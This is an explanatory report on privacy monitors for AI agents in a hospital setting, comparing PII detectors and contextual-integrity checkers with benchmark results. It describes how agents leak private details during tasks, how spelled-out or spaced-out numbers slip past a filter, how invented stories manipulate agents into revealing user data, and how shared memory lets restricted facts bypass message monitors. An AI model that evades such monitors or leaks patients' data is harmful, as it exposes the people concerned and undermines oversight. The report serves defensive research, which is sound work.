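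With good labels, a gate like this can keep a document out of every channel at once, including the reasoning, which no monitor on outputs or messages can do. Comparing a role with a label should also take far less time than having a language model read the text. The gate can't help when the system needs the sensitive data for its task, such as summarising a chart, and it doesn't control what the assistant does with a document after receiving it. For example, a doctor may be entitled to a patient's whole chart, but if the doctor asks the assistant to book a follow-up, the assistant could still copy the chart into a request to another agent.

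The hospital would therefore still need a monitor on messages and tool calls, but that monitor would have less to catch. Because each label covers a whole document, storing appointment details separately from medical histories would also help, since the gate could then give a scheduling agent the appointment details without the histories.

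## Finding and masking personal details in text

A monitor on messages and tool calls has to find personal details in whatever a nurse or an agent writes, whereas a gate that compares labels doesn't read the text. Suppose a nurse at Texas Children's Hospital types "Dana Reyes seen at TCH 3/14, call mom on 713-555-0142". The phone number has a recognisable format, and although the name doesn't, the surrounding words suggest that it is a name. "TCH" looks like any other medical abbreviation to someone who doesn't know that it stands for the hospital.

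Developers use three kinds of detector to find personal details in text. One combines patterns with a name recogniser, another is a small model trained to label every token, and the third is a general language model with a prompt that describes what to mask. Which works best depends heavily on the text.

### Patterns and name recognisers

Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, runs a set of recognisers that each look for one or more types of identifier. Based on the description in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, it would handle the nurse's phone number roughly as follows:

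1. A regular expression, which is a formula for a text format such as "three digits, three digits, four digits", matches 713-555-0142. The recogniser records the type of identifier, where it starts and ends, and a confidence score.
2. For some types, further code tests whether the match is valid. The last digit of a credit card number depends on the other digits, so about nine in ten random numbers fail this test.
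3. A context enhancer looks for related words nearby, such as "call" or "phone", and raises the score if it finds one.
4. The software masks the number if the score is above a threshold that the hospital has set.

Finding names requires a separate model, trained on text with the names marked, that uses the surrounding words to spot new ones. Presidio uses a model from the spaCy language toolkit by default.

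Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, measured how much the name recogniser adds and how long it takes. They tested four designs on 100 synthetic résumés, which contained 900 personal details to remove and 600 business terms to keep. Every design also searched for the applicant's name, because a company processing a résumé already knows whose it is. The design that used only patterns and this search took a median of 0.20 ms per résumé and caught 88.9% of the details. It missed the names of all 100 referees, because a name like "Greta Fontaine" has no format that a pattern could match.

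Presidio caught all 900 details in a median of 37.59 ms. A leaner design, which used patterns for everything except names and ran only the part of spaCy that finds names, also caught them all, in 13.48 ms. Both delays are small compared with the 9,120 ms the language model took to process a request in the comparison workload.

The test was easier than the perfect scores suggest, because all the résumés followed one template and the 100 referees shared just five names. The whole improvement over pattern matching came from recognising those five names. The name recogniser also labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person until the team added a list of words to ignore. Yashwant and colleagues expect every design to miss some details in messy real text.

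Some designs replace each distinct value with a numbered placeholder, such as PERSON_1, so a model reading a masked résumé can tell the applicant from the referee. It couldn't do this if every name became REDACTED. But an applicant's full name and first name count as distinct values and get different placeholders, so one person can look like two.

### A trained classifier: Privacy Filter

OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter in April. It began as a small language model that predicts the next token. OpenAI replaced the output layer so that the model labels each input token, and changed the attention so that the model uses the text on both sides of a token. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million per token, so a hospital could run it on a laptop.

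de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, list eight categories: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels. They mark the token that begins an identifier, a token inside it, the token that ends it, and an identifier that consists of one token. One more label means that a token is not personal, which gives 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels. The model scores all 33 for every token in a single pass through the text.

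Picking the best label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose that "Dana" and "Reyes" are one token each and get these scores:

- "Dana": 0.6 for beginning a name, 0.3 for being a complete name, 0.1 for not personal.
- "Reyes": 0.5 for not personal, 0.45 for ending a name, 0.05 for everything else.

Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately would give "begins a name" followed by "not personal", a name that never ends. Privacy Filter's decoder rules out such sequences and compares only valid ones. Ignoring the decoder's settings, a two-token name scores 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. "Dana" as a complete name followed by an ordinary word scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and two ordinary words score 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The decoder therefore masks "Dana Reyes" as one name. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best sequence for a whole document without trying every combination.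 Six settings make the decoder more or less likely to start, continue or end a mask, so a hospital can raise recall by accepting lower precision.

Privacy Filter had 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision on its main benchmark, PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset in six languages. These scores are calculated over tokens and give an F1 of 0.960. When de Bourcy and colleagues counted complete identifiers instead, F1 was 0.926, because masking only half of an address then counts as an error.

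The filter did much worse on SPY, a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations that differs from the filter's training data. F1 was 0.545, with 79.5% recall and 41.4% precision. Further training on 1% of SPY's training examples raised F1 to 0.879, and training on 10% raised it to 0.962. Some of this gain came from learning SPY's labeling rules. SPY counts only details about the person asking the question, so the original filter lost precision whenever it masked somebody else's name, even though a hospital would usually want that name masked.

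Such tuning doesn't always work so well. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) trained an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,592 of SPY's medical examples, and it reached an F1 of only 0.477.

Privacy Filter also relies on nearby clues. In a test with simple English sentences, its recall was 0.863 when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the identifier, 0.705 when the phrase came after it, and 0.584 without any clue. Recall fell especially sharply for phone numbers, from 0.919 with a clue before the number to 0.318 without one. Email addresses barely needed clues because their format is easy to recognize. This reliance on clues may help explain the low recall of Ogundoyin and Ikram's detector on tool calls and memory.

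In another test, a user said that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. The filter's recall fell as the distance between the clue and the number grew. Unusual formatting also lowered recall, to 0.674 for numbers spelled out as words and 0.631 for identifiers broken up by extra spaces. Both formats are easy to produce, so a supervised system could use them to get a phone number past the filter.

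The eight categories are fixed unless the hospital trains the model further. They don't include diagnoses or hospital abbreviations, so the filter would have no obvious label for "TCH".

### Prompting a general language model

To use a prompted language model, the hospital writes a prompt containing the masking rules, a few examples and the text. The model can return a list of identifiers, which ordinary software then finds and masks, or it can rewrite the text with placeholders. Rewriting is riskier because the model may also drop or change words unrelated to privacy. The main advantage of prompting is that the hospital can add "TCH" to the rules by typing a sentence.

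Prompting a language model is slower, however, and usually means sending the text to an outside company unless the hospital runs the model itself. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, timed several detectors on 49 medical notes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 5.6 seconds and cost just under one cent per note. TiDE, a system that Stanford built for medical records, processed all 49 notes in 27 seconds on a local computer.

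### The Texas Children's Hospital study

The main part of the study by Palacios and colleagues used 100 real notes from the hospital's cancer service. Trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in them, of which 72% were dates and 22% were names. The team gave eight language models a prompt based on HIPAA's 18 types of identifier and compared them with OpenMed PII (a trained classifier), TiDE, and two simpler tools.

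Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average F1 of 0.918. In the main run, it had 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. TiDE had an F1 of 0.779 and 75.9% recall. Pattern matching alone had 96.4% precision but found only 57.4% of the identifiers. The language models' advantage was largest for identifiers without a standard format. For example, TiDE found 47.9% of phone numbers, while the four best language models averaged 49 percentage points more.

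TiDE can normally look up a patient's known details in the hospital's database, but the team switched this off so that every system worked from the same text. This probably made little difference. On the 49 notes used for timing, which came from the hospital's neurology patients, TiDE's recall was 97.6% without the lookup and 97.1% with it. Both were higher than any language model's recall, and the best language model's F1 score was only slightly higher than TiDE's, at 0.894 compared with 0.866. These notes contained mostly ordinary names and dates, so a hospital with similar notes might prefer TiDE because it is faster.

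The cancer notes were harder because they were full of local identifiers, such as "TCH", the names of hospital buildings and staff pager numbers. Of Sonnet's 211 misses, 61 were local identifiers. Palacios and colleagues argue that these identifiers fall under HIPAA's catch-all category because they can help identify a child.

The team then added four categories of local identifier to the prompt, with examples, and Sonnet caught 48 of the 61. It also began to mask harmless text. A third prompt therefore listed things to leave alone, including clock times, lab results, drug doses and ages under 90. The averages over five runs were as follows:

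| Prompt for Sonnet 4.6 | Recall, 100 notes | Precision, 100 notes | Recall, 10 notes with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA's 18 types | 95.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| Local identifiers added | 97.5% | 80.7% | 98.0% |
| Warnings against over-masking added | 96.9% | 82.9% | 98.1% |

The last column exists because the human annotators had missed identifiers too. The language models masked 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as false alarms. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged every one a real identifier. The team then went through the ten notes where the models' output differed most from the annotators' labels and marked every occurrence of the terms the expert had confirmed. This added 227 identifiers to the 1,531 already marked. The plain HIPAA prompt had the best F1 with the original labels, but with the corrected labels it missed about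 15% of the identifiers, compared with about 2% for the other two prompts.

This result is not good evidence that recall would reach 98% elsewhere. Palacios and colleagues wrote the longer prompts after studying Sonnet's errors on the same ten notes, which they had chosen because disagreement was greatest there. The corrected labels also added the kinds of term that the longer prompts name, which favours those prompts. The finding that the human labels were incomplete is better supported, and it matters to any hospital that plans to score a monitor against its own staff's annotations.

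The prompts didn't suit every model either. Adding local identifiers lowered MiniMax M2.5's recall by 14 percentage points. The warnings against over-masking raised the precision of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from 19.8% with the plain prompt to 92.4%.

### Why a second pass added nothing

One way to catch more identifiers is to have a second model check the first model's work. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 set-ups that called a model more than once per note. In some, Sonnet reread its own output for anything it had missed. In others, Sonnet masked as much as possible, and Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the result and restored harmless words. They also had several models vote on each identifier.

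None of the 14 methods had a higher F1 than a single pass with the best prompt. The top three methods, including the single pass, averaged between 0.906 and 0.908 on the ten relabelled notes. F1 for the version with an auditor varied widely, from 0.890 to 0.942 over five runs, and was below the single pass in four of them.

The main reason is that the second model had no information that the first lacked. Each note fitted into one prompt, so both models read the same words. Sonnet initially lacked the rule that "TCH" counts as an identifier, and rereading the note couldn't supply it. Once the rule was in the prompt, the first pass caught 222 of the 227 added identifiers, leaving five for a second pass to find.

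Extra passes also created new errors. When Sonnet rewrote its own output freely, it sometimes reformatted the text or added commentary, and false alarms ranged from 532 to 1,524 across three runs on the 100 notes. Another set-up sent a note back for correction if a checker found at least four wrongly masked items. Most notes had one to three, so the checker never sent any back. Voting among three runs of the same set-up didn't help because the runs tended to make the same mistakes. Different models also miss some of the same details.

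A second pass could still help if it had new information. Other researchers have reported better recall from multiple passes over long documents split into pieces, and Palacios and colleagues attribute the difference to the splitting. A list of the hospital's buildings would also give a checker new information, although the hospital could equally put that list in the first prompt.

Recall and precision matter here as well as F1. A vote among Sonnet and two other models raised recall from 98.1% to 98.6% and lowered precision from 84.4% to 83.2%. On the 1,758 identifiers in the relabelled notes, that means about 25 misses instead of 33. A hospital that cares far more about misses than false alarms might accept three model calls per note for this improvement, but it is small and was measured on ten notes.

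### Why a good score on one dataset can mislead

Presidio caught every detail in the synthetic résumés, but it did badly on conversations between maths tutors and their students. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, built a dataset called MathEd-PII from 1,000 online tutoring sessions. On this dataset, Presidio's recall was 74.7% and its precision 25.4%, for an F1 of 0.379. It flagged 3,386 false dates, though the dataset had only a handful of real ones, because fractions such as 4/12 look like dates. It also missed names that students hadn't capitalised, so it could find the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

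Prompted language models reached an F1 of up to 0.821. Prompts that explain the mathematical setting contributed little to this score, although Zhou and colleagues credit them for it. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.818 with a basic prompt and 0.821 when told which messages were mathematical. A general warning about maths lowered its score to 0.796.

More importantly for a privacy monitor, almost all of the improvement over Presidio was in precision. Gemini's recall was 76.4%, so it still missed nearly a quarter of the identifiers. The comparison may also slightly favour language models, because the tutoring company had removed the original details before sharing the data, and a language model helped to decide which removals had been correct.

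In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test, with 51 types of personal information in 25 languages. They ran five detectors on 1,000 of its synthetic records and counted any overlap with an identifier of the right type as a success. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.918 in Texas, had the highest F1 here at 0.636. Privacy Filter scored 0.512 and Presidio scored 0.195.

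Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive details, such as cities and job titles, but only 7% of the most sensitive, which include religion, health and criminal offences. Sonnet found 77% of the most sensitive details, although Vats and colleagues warn that these may be more explicit in the synthetic text than in real text. Presidio also found just 2% of partial identifiers, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number, while Sonnet found 84%.

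Privacy Filter is less useful than its 57% recall on the most sensitive details suggests. Much of that recall came from its broad labels for accounts and IDs, and it still had trouble with categories such as religion.

Uppala tested several of these detectors on other datasets, so their scores can be compared. The figures are F1 scores, except those for the résumés.

| Text | Presidio | Privacy Filter | Best prompted model | Source |
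|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic résumés | 100% recall | not tested | not tested | Yashwant and colleagues |
| Synthetic text from AI4Privacy | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.543 | Uppala |
| Synthetic medical questions (SPY) | 0.273 | 0.464 | 0.702 | Uppala |
| Maths tutoring | 0.379 | not tested | 0.821 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Records in 25 languages | 0.195 | 0.512 | 0.636 | Vats and colleagues |

Some of this variation comes from the text, as with fractions that look like dates, and some from what each dataset counts as personal. In SPY, only details about the person asking the question count, while a detector tested on REDACT has to report job titles and even identifiers that someone has already masked. A hospital probably wouldn't mind if its monitor didn't report a name that was already hidden.

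The scoring method also matters. Privacy Filter's F1 on REDACT fell from 0.512 to 0.171 when a mask had to start and end in exactly the right place. Under that rule, a mask that hides a whole name but also covers an extra comma counts as a failure.

The evidence on how well Privacy Filter works in different languages is especially confusing. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on synthetic text and found an F1 of 0.895 in Russian and 0.878 in Arabic. Uppala tested it on names in encyclopaedic text and found an F1 of 0.027 in Ukrainian and 0.038 in Farsi, which is written in Arabic script. Uppala concludes that the filter fails outside the Latin alphabet. But in the same test it scored only 0.05 in Italian and 0.07 in Portuguese, though de Bourcy and colleagues report more than 0.92 for both.

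One possible reason is that encyclopaedias mostly name public figures, whose names the filter shouldn't mask, but this wouldn't explain the English score of 0.397. A hospital with many Ukrainian patients can't rely on published scores and would have to test the filter on its own notes.

### How many notes come out clean

The annotators in Texas found identifiers in 97 of the 100 notes, an average of about 55 in each. If a monitor has 96% recall and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 55 is

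0.96^55 ≈ 0.106,

so only about 11% of the notes come out clean. The average note still contains 2.2 identifiers. To get 95% of such notes clean, the monitor would need a recall of about 99.9%.

However, misses in real notes are not independent. A model that doesn't recognise "TCH" as an identifier may miss it every time it appears, and Palacios and colleagues found that recall was lowest in notes with many local identifiers. When misses cluster like this, more notes have none at the same overall recall. In 100 notes with 55 identifiers each, 96% recall means 220 misses. If each affected note had ten misses, 22 notes would be affected and the other 78 would have none.

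The results from Texas lie between these extremes. With the plain HIPAA prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 had 98.3% recall and left about 60% of the notes clean. That recall would have left about 39% clean if misses were independent and every note had 55 identifiers. No model left more than 65% of the notes clean.

Besides clustering, the difference could also come from the notes' lengths, which varied greatly. Suppose half the notes had 10 identifiers and half had 100, for the same average of 55. At 96% recall with independent misses, about 66% of the short notes and 2% of the long ones would be clean, or 34% overall instead of 11%. The 60% figure is also somewhat high because it relies on the original labels, so a note could count as clean even if it still contained a "TCH" that the annotators had overlooked.

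When missed identifiers cluster in a few notes, fewer patients are exposed, but a note with ten surviving identifiers makes re-identification much easier than a note with one. Clustering also helps the hospital focus its staff's time. If most misses occur in long notes full of building names and pager numbers, staff can check those notes and leave the rest to the monitor. The hospital should therefore measure the share of notes with no surviving identifiers for each type of note, because that share can't be calculated from overall recall.

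How the monitor masks text also affects how much harm a missed identifier does. In a note full of placeholders, a surviving name is obviously real. TiDE instead replaces identifiers with realistic invented ones, so a reader who sees "Dana Reyes" can't easily tell whether it is the patient's name or a substitute.

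## Judging whether a disclosure fits its context

Suppose Tom Walsh works in a hospital's billing office and has chemotherapy there on Tuesdays. A message containing his name and the word "chemotherapy" is routine if it goes to his oncologist, but a serious breach if it goes to a colleague. A tool that detects identifiers gives the same result in both cases. Masking both details would make the message useless to the oncologist, and masking only the name might not protect Tom from a colleague who has noticed his absences.

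A longer list of forbidden details doesn't solve the problem, because whether a detail is suitable to share often depends on the task. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to label 26 kinds of personal information as suitable or unsuitable to share in eight everyday tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or preparing for a doctor's appointment. Six kinds, including Social Security numbers and religious beliefs, were unsuitable in every task, and the other 20 were suitable in some tasks but not others. Some labels are debatable even though the team checked them by hand. For example, the model labeled holiday preferences as suitable to share with a job recruiter, on the grounds that an employer needs certainty when scheduling shifts.

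### The five parts of an information flow

Contextual integrity treats each disclosure as a flow of information with five parts. Suppose the colleague asks the hospital's scheduling assistant when Tom is free on Tuesday, and the assistant replies that he has chemotherapy from 10 to 11. Changing any one of the five parts could make the reply acceptable.

| Part | In the assistant's reply | A change that could make it acceptable |
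|---|---|---|
| Sender | The scheduling assistant | Tom tells the colleague himself |
| Recipient | The colleague | Tom's oncologist |
| Subject | Tom | The colleague, asking about their own appointment |
| Type of information | The reason for an absence | Only the fact that Tom is busy from 10 to 11 |
| Condition of transfer | Tom told the personnel office in confidence, to arrange sick leave | Tom has asked the assistant to explain his absences |

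The last part, called the transmission principle in the theory, is often the hardest for a monitor to establish, because Tom may never have written down that he spoke in confidence.

Language models can often make this judgement when asked. In tests from *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model correctly classified private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time, but it still leaked private details in 33.1% of cases when it had a task to do. Its prompt told it to respect privacy, but its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy. One typical line was "All information is relevant, I'm gonna draft an email now".

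Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found the same weakness in 15 agents that work across a user's messages, calendar and other apps. On average, the agents leaked something inappropriate in 67.9% of tests. The 117 scenarios came from a search for situations in which agents would leak, so this average doesn't estimate everyday leakage. The differences between agents are more informative, and again show that success at the task doesn't indicate discretion. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything the task required in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%.

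### Listing and judging each flow

Wang and colleagues designed PrivacyChecker to make a model apply its knowledge of privacy before it acts. With Tom's calendar, it would work as follows:

1. The model lists every flow of information that the task could involve and fills in the five parts of each. One flow would tell the colleague that Tom is busy from 10 to 11, and another would tell the colleague why.
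2. The model answers Yes or No for each flow, with a short reason. It should allow the first and refuse the second.
3. The model writes the reply, leaving out whatever it refused or stating it more generally. The colleague learns only that Tom is busy.

An organisation can add its own guidelines, based on HIPAA for instance. The basic version puts all the steps in one prompt, so the supervised system checks itself. Wang and colleagues also built a version closer to a monitor, a separate tool that the agent must call for approval before it sends an email.

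The paper tests the basic version on 493 cases from PrivacyLens, an existing benchmark in which an agent must take a final action such as sending an email. Leakage fell from 33.1% to 8.3% with GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% with DeepSeek-R1. The paper reports a reduction of more than 75% across models, but only DeepSeek-R1 improved that much. With Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, leakage fell by 39–48%, which is a concern for any hospital that wants to run a small, cheap monitor.

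DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 cases. In 18, it wrongly judged a flow to be acceptable, and in 3 it missed the flow. In another 11, it correctly judged the flow unacceptable but disclosed the information anyway. The team attributed the other four to unreliable scoring. Ordinary software that holds back a message after the model answers "No" could presumably prevent many of the 11 leaks, but not the 18 caused by wrong judgments.

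Writing the judgements down also helped Qwen3-14B, whose leak rate rose from 15.9% to 30.6% when it had to judge the flows without stating its conclusions. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 8.3% to 4.3% when it was given the correct list of flows, so about half its leaks may have come from errors in its own list.

In a more realistic test, OpenAI's o3 retrieved information from live Gmail and Notion accounts in 150 cases. It leaked in 26.3% of them without PrivacyChecker, 8.0% with PrivacyChecker's instructions in its main prompt, and 5.3% with PrivacyChecker as a separate tool. But when the request came from another agent, the tool did slightly worse than the prompt, at 8.7% compared with 6.7%. The differences between the prompt and the tool amount to three or four cases, too few to show which placement is better. PrivacyChecker was less effective on 36 harder cases involving three tools, where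 it reduced leakage only from 28.6% to 16.7%, often because the model missed an information flow or described it ambiguously.

### Choosing the data before the conversation starts

If a privacy check takes the whole conversation as input, an outsider can influence it through what they write. In one example from Bagdasarian and colleagues, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other party claims that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless they learn the user's age. One model treated revealing the age as a small concession. A rule against revealing passwords can be absolute, but there is nearly always some setting in which sharing health information is appropriate, so an attacker only has to make the agent respond as if it were in that setting.

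AirGapAgent, which predates PrivacyChecker, divides the work between two models to prevent this. The first, called the minimiser, reads the user's task and personal data and selects the fields the task needs. It never sees the outsider's messages. The second talks to the outsider and has only the selected fields, so the outsider can't extract the rest even with a persuasive story. If the restaurant has a good reason to ask for something else, the request goes to the user.

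With Google's Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent withheld 94.4% of the private information under normal questioning but only 45.2% when the outsider used invented stories. AirGapAgent withheld 96.7% when the outsider used such stories. But in normal use, it answered 88.7% of appropriate questions correctly, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent.

Those figures come from the easier tasks and from multiple-choice answers. On the full set, AirGapAgent withheld 93.2% of the private information under manipulation, and 84.2% when the model had to write its own answers. Gemini Ultra also produced the labels that defined a correct decision, which probably raised its score.

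The minimiser works much better when the user describes the task specifically. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a broad area, such as health or scheduling, the share of private information it withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even though nobody tried to manipulate it. A hospital that gave its agents vague instructions would lose much of the protection. A permitted field can also reveal a forbidden one, as when an email address contains the person's name.

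### Dividing the judgement among three agents

In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated the steps further. In their main test, three people in a meeting discuss ordinary business and a secret about a colleague before that colleague joins them. An AI system then has to write a summary that includes the ordinary business but not the secret. In the three-agent design, an Extractor lists what people discussed, a Checker marks each item as private or public, and an Executor writes the summary.

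| Design | GPT-4o: leaked the secret | GPT-4o: omitted public information | Llama 3.1 70B: leaked the secret | Llama 3.1 70B: omitted public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| One agent told to follow the same steps | 2.0% | 32.5% | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| Three agents, best version for each model | 8.5% | 10.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

A single agent that followed the steps leaked very little, but its summaries often left out things the colleague should have seen. Using three agents mainly helped keep the summaries useful. The headline result, an 18-point reduction in leaks with GPT-4o, comes from a different three-agent version, which omitted public information in 20.0% of cases.

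The best version also differed between models. GPT-4o did best when the Executor received every item, marked private or public, but couldn't read the transcript. Llama did best when the Checker passed on only the public items and the Executor could also read the transcript. So a hospital would have to test the arrangement with its own model.

Mistakes by the earlier agents carry through to the summary. In one version, GPT-4o's Executor received only the items that the Checker had passed as public, not the transcript, yet 15.0% of its summaries contained the secret, so the Checker must have let it through. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using a strong model as the Checker. They also note that someone has to write the Checker's privacy rules by hand for each field, such as medicine or finance.

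### What the judgement costs when a team shares one system

Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025 and an agent working for one person. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in workplaces where several people share the same AI system. The benchmark has 265 scenarios based on nine kinds of decision, such as whether a hospital patient can go home. In one such scenario, the doctor reports that the patient is stable, a physiotherapist reports that the patient needs help walking, and a social worker confirms that there is support at home. The discharge coordinator's agent needs only these three facts.

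Each fact has two labels. One records whether the fact should affect the decision, and the other lists the users who may know it. It is always possible to make the right decision without breaking either rule.

The team compared three layouts. In the first, one agent has everyone's data. In the other two, each user has an agent with only that user's data, and the agents communicate either through a coordinator or directly with each other. The table below gives the share of inappropriate facts that the system disclosed and, for two of the models, the share of needed facts that it gathered.

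| Layout | Inappropriate facts disclosed, average of eight models | GPT-5.6-Sol: disclosed | GPT-5.6-Sol: needed facts gathered | Claude Fable 5.1: disclosed | Claude Fable 5.1: needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.8% | 24.8% | 97.0% | 40.3% | 98.7% |
| Coordinator | 26.4% | 16.1% | 58.9% | 18.1% | 82.9% |
| Direct messages | 19.0% | 9.2% | 53.9% | 11.4% | 67.5% |

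Separating the data reduced inappropriate disclosures, largely because the agents shared less of everything. With every layout and model, the agents disclosed something they shouldn't have or missed a needed fact in at least 79.6% of runs. For the single agent this figure is 100% by definition, because all users share one agent that has all the data. The disclosure rates are also somewhat high because they count a fact as disclosed if it leaked in any of three runs, whereas the figures for needed facts are averages.

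Gupta and colleagues then added PrivacyChecker to the single GPT-5.6-Sol agent. Inappropriate disclosures fell from 24.8% to about 6%, but the agent gathered only 77.9% of the needed facts, down from 97.0%. Wang and colleagues had reported only a small loss of helpfulness with GPT-4o, from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 3. A general rating like this could easily hide a missing fact, and if that fact is that a patient has nobody at home, the discharge decision could be wrong.

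PrivacyChecker still compares well with the alternatives. With GPT-5.6-Sol, it leaked less and kept more of the needed facts than giving users separate agents did, although users still share one agent that has all the data. Another filter, Privasis, also reduced disclosures to 6% but kept only 74.6% of the needed facts. Replacing the agent with a small model trained for privacy raised disclosures to 76.2%.

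#### Which facts leak

The single GPT-5.6-Sol agent disclosed only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, compared with 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but shouldn't have influenced the decision. It would probably leave out Tom's religion but might well mention his chemotherapy when explaining why he is busy at 10. A monitor that removes only unrelated personal facts would therefore catch very little. A monitor also has to shorten sentences such as "Tom can't meet at 10 because he has chemotherapy" to "Tom can't meet at 10."

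The agent leaked much less when the researchers gave it a clean version of each useful fact and marked the private details. But to provide that help, someone would already have had to judge which details were appropriate to share.

#### What memory changes

Adding memory appeared to help at first. In the layout with direct messages, GPT-5.6-Sol gathered 14–25 percentage points more of the needed facts when each agent had both its own memory and access to a shared one. Under the strictest privacy instructions, inappropriate disclosures in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%.

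But the agents were sending fewer messages because they could read the information in memory instead. A hospital that monitored only messages would have seen an improvement, even though the share of restricted facts that reached unauthorized users rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

#### How reliable the scores are

Two inexpensive language models, Hy3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, decided whether each fact appeared in the agents' text. Gupta and colleagues compared them with 768 human judgements and found 88.7% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.775. Agreement was lowest, at 85.0%, on the information agents gathered before making a decision, the source of the 24.8% and 6% figures. The true agreement may be lower, because the team used the same human judgements to choose the two models and decide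 how to combine their answers. The large fall with PrivacyChecker is probably real, but a difference of a few points between two filters means little.

The team also hired IT specialists to check the labels on 600 facts. The specialists agreed with 86.5% of the labels on whether a fact was appropriate to use. In 80 of the 81 disagreements, they accepted a fact labeled inappropriate, so the benchmark is stricter than they were. They reviewed only the IT scenarios, not the hospital discharge ones.

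### Disclosures that add up or travel on

Judging each disclosure separately can miss cumulative disclosure, in which fairly harmless answers together reveal something private. An assistant might tell Tom's colleague in March that he is away every third Tuesday, and in April that he needs a parking space near the cancer ward. Together, these answers reveal that he is probably having treatment. A disclosure can also become harmful when the recipient passes it on. The assistant may properly tell the personnel office's agent why Tom is away, and that agent may then copy its notes to another agent that emails the whole team.

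Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, published a method in October that checks for both problems. It is called task-graph contextual integrity. The task graph is a map of the workflow, with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the plan expects information to pass. The system also keeps a record, D(v), of what each recipient v has already received. Before releasing a fact a about a person d, a language model judges every transfer on the planned route P:

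Allowed(d, a, P) = the logical AND of OK(d, u, v, a, ρ | D(v)) over every transfer u → v in P

Here u is the sender and ρ is the condition of transfer, which takes the recipient's task into account. The AND means one unacceptable transfer makes the whole route unacceptable. If the route has only one transfer and the recipient has no history, the formula reduces to the ordinary five-part check.

Suppose Tom's diagnosis would pass from memory to the assistant, then to the personnel agent, and finally to the agent that emails the team. The judge accepts the first two transfers and refuses the third. The stricter mode, Full-Scope, then doesn't release the diagnosis at all. The other mode, Auto-Region, releases it to the first two agents and puts a filter in front of the third. The filter removes the diagnosis even if the personnel agent has reworded it, or blocks the whole message if it can't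 separate the diagnosis from the rest.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 144 cases in which four agents work together and one or two of them are compromised. Each case has 30 remembered facts, but the task requires only seven of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agents and GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge.

| Protection | Unauthorised disclosures per run | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 81.0% |
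| Check when a fact leaves memory, using the recipient's history | 10.47 | 83.3% |
| Check each transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 77.9% |

Looking ahead prevented most of the disclosures that remained when the judge checked each transfer as it happened. This may be because a fact has to pass several judgements before it leaves memory, so a single mistaken approval does less damage.

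The loss of accuracy is small only with a good judge. When Haiku was both agent and judge, accuracy fell from 81.0% without protection to 62.2% under Full-Scope. Full-Scope also used more judge tokens per run than Auto-Region (144,500 compared with 133,100), because agents that didn't receive a fact often queried memory for it again.

The method assumes that the workflow stays fixed during a task. That suits routine appointment booking, but an agent may discover halfway through that it has to consult an insurer. The system blocks messages to recipients that aren't on the graph, so the diagnosis would stay private but the task might stall. The record of what recipients know covers only monitored channels, so it wouldn't include anything Tom's colleague had heard over lunch.

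### Judging the consequences before acting

*PrivacyFlow* (October 2026) doesn't need a fixed map of the workflow, and it tries to estimate what recipients already know. Before an agent acts, a separate planning stage goes through the following steps:

1. It rates how sensitive the information is and looks for moves between settings, such as from a family conversation to a public post.
2. It drafts a plan and notes where each piece of data came from, whom it concerns and why someone collected it. It also estimates each recipient's existing knowledge.
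3. It simulates what each recipient could infer by combining the new information with that knowledge.
4. It checks every planned flow, including the inferences, against the norms of the original setting.
5. It approves the plan, blocks it or asks the user. It can also revise the plan first by omitting a detail, making it less precise or masking it.

The third step addresses messages that reveal a secret without stating it. In one test, an agent sent a manager a meeting agenda that mentioned "SIV procedure deviations" and "remediation actions". The manager was the subject of a confidential audit and could have worked that out from the agenda.

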